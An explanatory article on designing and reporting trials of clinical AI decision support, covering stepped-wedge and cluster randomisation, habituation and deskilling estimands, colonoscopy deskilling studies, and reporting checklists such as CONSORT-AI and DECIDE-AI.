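Once clinicians can see the advice, it is easiest to compare results from before and after the AI was introduced, but patients, staff and workload may also have changed over that period. In a staged roll-out, or stepped-wedge trial, several sites introduce the AI at different times, in random order.

Suppose three hospitals start using the AI in February, March and April. In March, researchers can compare the two hospitals that have it with the one still waiting. A winter flu epidemic or a change in national guidelines should affect all three.

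In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals start using the AI at different times until all of them have it. The trial uses ordinary patients, clinicians and working conditions. But it takes a long time, and most of the observations with AI come from the later months, so the result depends on how well researchers adjust for changes over time. Hospitals that start early also have more practice by the end, and researchers may mistake the effect of that practice for a change in the AI's value. Wang and Baiocchi found only two stepped-wedge trials among the 274 randomised trials of AI-assisted decisions in their review.

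### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

A trial can assign the AI to patients, clinicians or whole sites. Randomising patients, as MASAI did, makes the two groups of patients similar and requires the fewest participants. But the same clinicians may treat patients in both groups. If they learn something from the AI, they will probably use it for patients in the control group too. This is contamination between trial arms. If control patients receive a share k of the AI's benefit, then

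measured effect = (1 − k) × true effect.

If the true effect is 5 points and k is 30%, the trial will measure 3.5 points.

Randomising clinicians, as in the second Kenyan trial, prevents them from carrying their own experience with the AI into the control group. But there are far fewer clinicians than patients, so the groups may differ in skill. Colleagues also talk to one another and share equipment. For example, if an AI leads some doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds will be available for the control group.

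Randomising whole sites prevents most of this contamination. The cost is a much larger trial, because patients at one site tend to resemble each other. If there are m patients per site and the correlation between them is ρ, the trial is worth about as much as one with

total patients / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent patients. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients at each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,670 independent ones. Chance differences between hospitals can also be large when there are only ten in each group.

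### Effects that appear with repeated use

After a year of using an AI, a clinician may have learned when it tends to be wrong, stopped paying attention to its alerts or got out of practice at working alone. Wang and Baiocchi propose four estimands (quantities for a study to estimate) that account for such changes. Each compares how the same clinicians would do on a new case, at the same point in time, after two different histories of AI use.

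| Effect | One history | The other history |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on every earlier case and this one | No AI at any time |
| Immediate | AI for the first time on this case | No AI at any time |
| Habituation | AI on every earlier case and this one | AI for the first time on this case |
| Skilling | AI on every earlier case but not this one | No AI at any time |

It follows from these definitions that

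global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

Suppose that after six months, clinicians who have never used the AI are right 70% of the time, and those using it for the first time are right 75% of the time. Clinicians who have used it all along are right 72% of the time with it and 66% without it. The immediate effect is +5 points, the habituation effect is −3 and the global effect is +2. The skilling effect is −4, so clinicians have become worse at working alone.

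If a hospital then switched the AI off on randomly chosen days, it would compare 72% with 66% and conclude that the AI adds 6 points. That figure is correct for clinicians who already depend on the AI, but it is three times the gain from introducing the AI.

A single short session cannot measure the habituation and skilling effects. On the first case, the habituation effect is zero by definition, because nobody has used the AI before. Later cases may show some adjustment, but an afternoon of 60 X-rays is a poor guide to six months of practice. To estimate the skilling effect, researchers have to take the AI away from people who have used it for a long time and compare them with people who never had it.

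Following clinicians for longer does not by itself show how getting used to an AI affects their decisions. They may improve because they have seen more patients, or do worse because their patients have become more difficult. To isolate the effect of getting used to the AI, researchers need to have some clinicians start using it later than others and compare new users with experienced ones in the same month.

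Most research has not used designs that come close to practice. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 75% of the trials took place in a laboratory or used vignettes, and only 19% examined whether the AI's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the AI was removed. The median participant made 28 decisions. These figures are approximate because it was a rapid review in which an AI tool screened the papers and one person checked the extracted data.

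Wang and Baiocchi also examine trials that randomly switch the AI on or off for each decision, as 52 of the 274 did. In one of their models, people become more likely to follow the AI as they use it more. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and full exposure raises the chance of following it by 20 percentage points. A long trial that provides the AI for half the cases will then underestimate the AI's effect on accuracy by 8 points, because participants get only half the exposure.

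The direction of this error depends on the model's assumption that people are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. Under that assumption, following a generally accurate AI more often always improves accuracy. If people instead became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, a trial with half the exposure could make the AI look better than it would be in full use.

Their proposed solution is a "stepped double wedge", in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, some start at different times and others stop at different times. This lets researchers estimate all four effects, but it needs many participants, and the median trial in the review had only 89. In simulations of growing reliance, the design had a smaller overall error than case-by-case randomisation only above about 175 participants when earlier exposure had a strong influence, and only above about 3,700 when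 the influence was weak.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who regularly use AI find fewer adenomas when they work without it.

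One study followed four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The examination date determined whether doctors had the AI, which marked possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

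The detection rate with AI comes from a press release on Scimex.

| Period | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If nothing else had changed, this drop would estimate the effect of using AI on the doctors' own skill, although they had used AI for only about half of their recent examinations. Detection with AI was 25.3%, so introducing AI would also have lowered detection by about 3 points overall. Yet a trial comparing only the later examinations, with and without AI, would have found that AI raised detection by about 3 points. Neither 3-point difference is statistically significant.

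Another explanation fits the same figures equally well. Something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection by 6 points in all the later examinations. In that case, AI did not harm the doctors' skills and improved detection by 3 points. Choosing between these explanations would require data from centres that did not introduce AI during the same months, and the study included no such centres.

One possible cause is a heavier workload. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors more tired or with less time. The real increase was probably larger, because the later figure leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. Budzyń and colleagues do not list how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel among their quality measures, though this would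 have helped to test the explanation.

Changes in patients' age and sex are a less likely cause of the fall in detection. After AI arrived, patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds ratio for finding an adenoma was about 0.73 before adjustment and 0.69 after, so adjustment moved it further from 1. But the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases, so other differences between patients could remain. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a longer-term trend might also explain the fall.

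It is also unclear how much the fall would matter to patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. There were too few cases to rule out harm, but the results suggest that most of the additional missed growths were less advanced.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task instead of simply losing skill. For example, they might search each image less carefully but take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. The detection rate with AI was no higher than before its introduction, however, so there is no sign that such a shift improved detection overall.

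Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, described the study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions. They also warned that a loss of skill in control groups could exaggerate the benefit of AI in randomised trials. In a pooled analysis of 20 such trials, AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. Nobody knows how much of that difference, if any, came from lost skill among doctors in the control groups.

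A newer study did not find a lasting loss of skill. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
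|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times those before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as in the Polish study is unlikely. The apparent lasting gain among inexperienced doctors mostly reflected a change in who performed the examinations. The three who had found the most polyps before AI performed 41% of the group's examinations in the first period but 71% in the last. Once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03).

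Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian study was not randomised either, and it had no group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last period, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

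The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and none of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to work entirely without AI.

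### What researchers have to report

Hospitals can judge how closely a study resembles their own work only if the researchers describe the study in enough detail. Three reporting checklists cover different kinds of AI study. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early tests in live clinical settings, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials.

| Checklist | Cases | Information | Users |
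|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI, with the general STARD list it extends | Eligibility, and whether the sample was consecutive, random or one of convenience | Whether people interpreting the test had clinical information | How the test is meant to fit into care |
| DECIDE-AI | How researchers recruited patients, and criteria for patients and data | The AI's inputs, its output and when users saw it | Recruitment, experience, training, and agreement with the AI |
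| CONSORT-AI | Criteria for patients and for input data | How researchers obtained the AI's input data and handled poor-quality data | Intended users, the expertise they need, and how the output affected decisions |

These checklists cover what researchers should disclose, not how they should design a study. Researchers can follow STARD-AI and still use a set of cases in which half are cancer and none come with a patient history, as long as they report both facts. CONSORT-AI covers in detail the information the AI received, but has no separate item on what else the clinician knew about the patient.

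DECIDE-AI covers repeated use more fully than the other reporting guidelines. Researchers who follow it report how much users were exposed to the AI and how users' performance changed as they learned to use it. CONSORT-AI has no equivalent item, so researchers can complete its checklist without reporting whether the AI's effect changed during the trial.

The FDA's guidance on reader studies, written for companies seeking approval for a device, recommends that the cases and readers represent the patients and clinicians for whom the device is intended, and that companies explain how they selected both. These recommendations are not legally binding, and a company may propose another approach. The guidance also does not require companies to follow readers through months of use.
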